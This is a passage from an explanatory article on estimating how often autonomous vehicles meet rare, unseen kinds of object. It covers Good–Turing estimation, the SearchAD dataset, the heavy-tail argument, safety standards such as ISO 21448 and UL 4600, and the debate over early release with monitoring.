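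The method assumes that future objects come from the same mix as the logged ones, so it fails if the company expands to a new city or the season changes. It also assumes that each object is a separate draw. If the company counts 200 video frames of one wheelbarrow as 200 objects, the wheelbarrow no longer appears exactly once in the log, and the estimate comes out too low.

The results also depend on what counts as a kind. Pinggera and colleagues counted 37 types of obstacle in all of Lost and Found, while Chan and colleagues counted nine in its test set. Finer categories usually produce more kinds that are seen only once, which raises the estimate.

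The most problematic assumption is that every object in the log is labeled correctly. If the car's own software fills in the log, a strange object that it labels "car" is counted as one more car. These mistakes make new objects look rarer than they are. Suppose this happened to 30 objects, each the only example of its kind. The log would then show 40 kinds seen once when the true count was 70, and the estimate would be 0.4% when it should be 0.7%.

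Careful human labelling avoids this problem but takes a lot of work. For *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) had people spend eight months checking 423,798 driving pictures from 11 collections for 90 rare kinds of object and scene, including donkeys, wheelchairs and forklifts. Each of the 30 rarest kinds appeared in fewer than 250 of the roughly 345,000 training and validation pictures, and some appeared in fewer than 50.

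The size of a collection was a poor guide to how many kinds of object it contained. WildDash has only 5,068 pictures, but they were taken in many parts of the world and contained 80 of the 90 kinds. The 80,314 pictures from nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, contained 56. A company that wants to discover new kinds may therefore learn more by spreading a few drives across many places than by driving repeatedly in one place.

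### What if the surprises never run out?

Companies often improve their software by driving until something goes wrong, fixing the problem and driving on. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that this may never make the cars safe enough. He worried that a large share of road surprises may belong to kinds that are each extremely rare, a pattern called a heavy tail.

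Imagine two places where a car meets one dangerous surprise every 10,000 miles on average. The first has ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100,000 miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per billion miles. A million miles of testing would produce about 100 surprises in either place.

In the place with ten kinds of surprise, engineers will almost certainly have seen and fixed them all. In the place with 100,000 kinds, the same amount of work will have fixed only about 100, which reduces the rate of surprises by 0.1%. The Good–Turing estimate is close to zero in the place with ten kinds, because each kind turns up about ten times, and close to 100% in the other, because nearly every surprise is the only one of its kind.

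The argument is weaker if one fix covers many kinds. A car that stops for any solid object in its path doesn't need separate fixes for sofas, pallets and wheelbarrows. Some surprises, such as smoke or a police officer's raised hand, still need a specific response, and this smaller group could have a heavy tail of its own. Koopman accepts that cars can be made to cope with novelty, and argues that they must also be able to detect when they are in a situation their designers didn't foresee.

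Nobody seems to know how heavy the tail of rare objects is on real roads. The SearchAD counts show that many kinds are rare, but its annotators looked only for the 90 kinds on their list, so we can't tell from the data how many others there are.

### What do safety standards ask for?

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers harm that happens when nothing has broken, for example because a classifier mislabels an object. It sorts driving scenarios into four groups:

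| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

If software labels scooter riders as "fixed object" and no one has noticed, the scenario is in area 3. Discovering the problem moves the scenario to area 2, and a successful fix moves it to area 1.

Developers can test known hazardous scenarios one by one, but they have to find unknown ones first. Under the standard, developers should search for them, for example through long road trials or randomised simulations, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They choose and justify their own targets, such as a distance to drive without hazardous behaviour. A distance target depends on the zero-failure bound and has the same weaknesses. The standard also calls for monitoring after release, since some unknown hazards will remain.

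UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. Koopman led the drafting. The standard doesn't set a passing score. It lists hazards and common oversights that the argument has to address, and it requires an independent assessment.

It also calls for companies to keep measuring whether the assumptions in the safety case are true. Suppose the safety case is based on cars meeting one unrecognised object every 10,000 miles, but the company logs five in that distance. The company would then have to revisit the safety case, even if no car had hit anything.

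ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI components in road vehicles. To follow it, developers set safety requirements for each component, check that the training and test data suit those requirements, and keep checking after release. A developer might have to explain why a pedestrian detector's training pictures include so few people in wheelchairs. The specification can't list every object that the data should include.

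Companies can mostly ignore these documents unless a law or contract requires them to comply. A planned UN regulation would have more force. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft on automated driving systems and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, with a vote scheduled for June. Under the treaty that governs these regulations, countries have six months to object after one is adopted, so this one could not take effect before about the start of 2027. A parallel text is meant for countries outside that treaty, such as the United States and China.

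The draft would require manufacturers to run a safety management system, present a safety case, pass track and road tests, and report how their cars behave in service. Like the other documents, it relies on several kinds of evidence rather than a fixed list of objects that every car must recognise.

### Should cars be released before the surprises run out?

The main argument for release with monitoring is that no test programme can find all the rare kinds of object first. A large fleet encounters new objects as they occur on real roads, and one fix can reach every car. Human drivers also go on killing people while release is delayed. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), another RAND report, Kalra and Groves modelled many possible futures and found that releasing self-driving cars when they were just 10% safer than human drivers usually saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

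Opponents reply that this makes other road users part of the test without their consent. A fix can also come too late to prevent a repeat, as when two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup within minutes of each other. Updates can introduce new faults, and one Waymo update led cars to set off too early around stopped school buses. A car that is safer on average may still fail in situations that any human driver would handle.

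Monitoring also tends to miss wrong labels that do no immediate harm. Suppose the software in a fleet of cars labels every scooter rider "fixed object", and one rider in a thousand moves into a car's path. The fleet will pass a thousand riders, on average, before the label causes a dangerous encounter. If the company reviews only crashes and hard braking, it will have no sign of the problem until then.

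The case for early release is therefore much stronger if the company also checks ordinary drives. It could start with a small fleet at low speeds and have people review a random sample of the objects its cars pass. If they check 300 objects and find no dangerous labels, the 1% bound applies to the roads where those cars drive, which no staged benchmark can establish. The same sample, labelled by people, would also suit the Good–Turing estimate. Reviewers would have to work from the raw camera and lidar recordings, because an object the software missed has no label to check.
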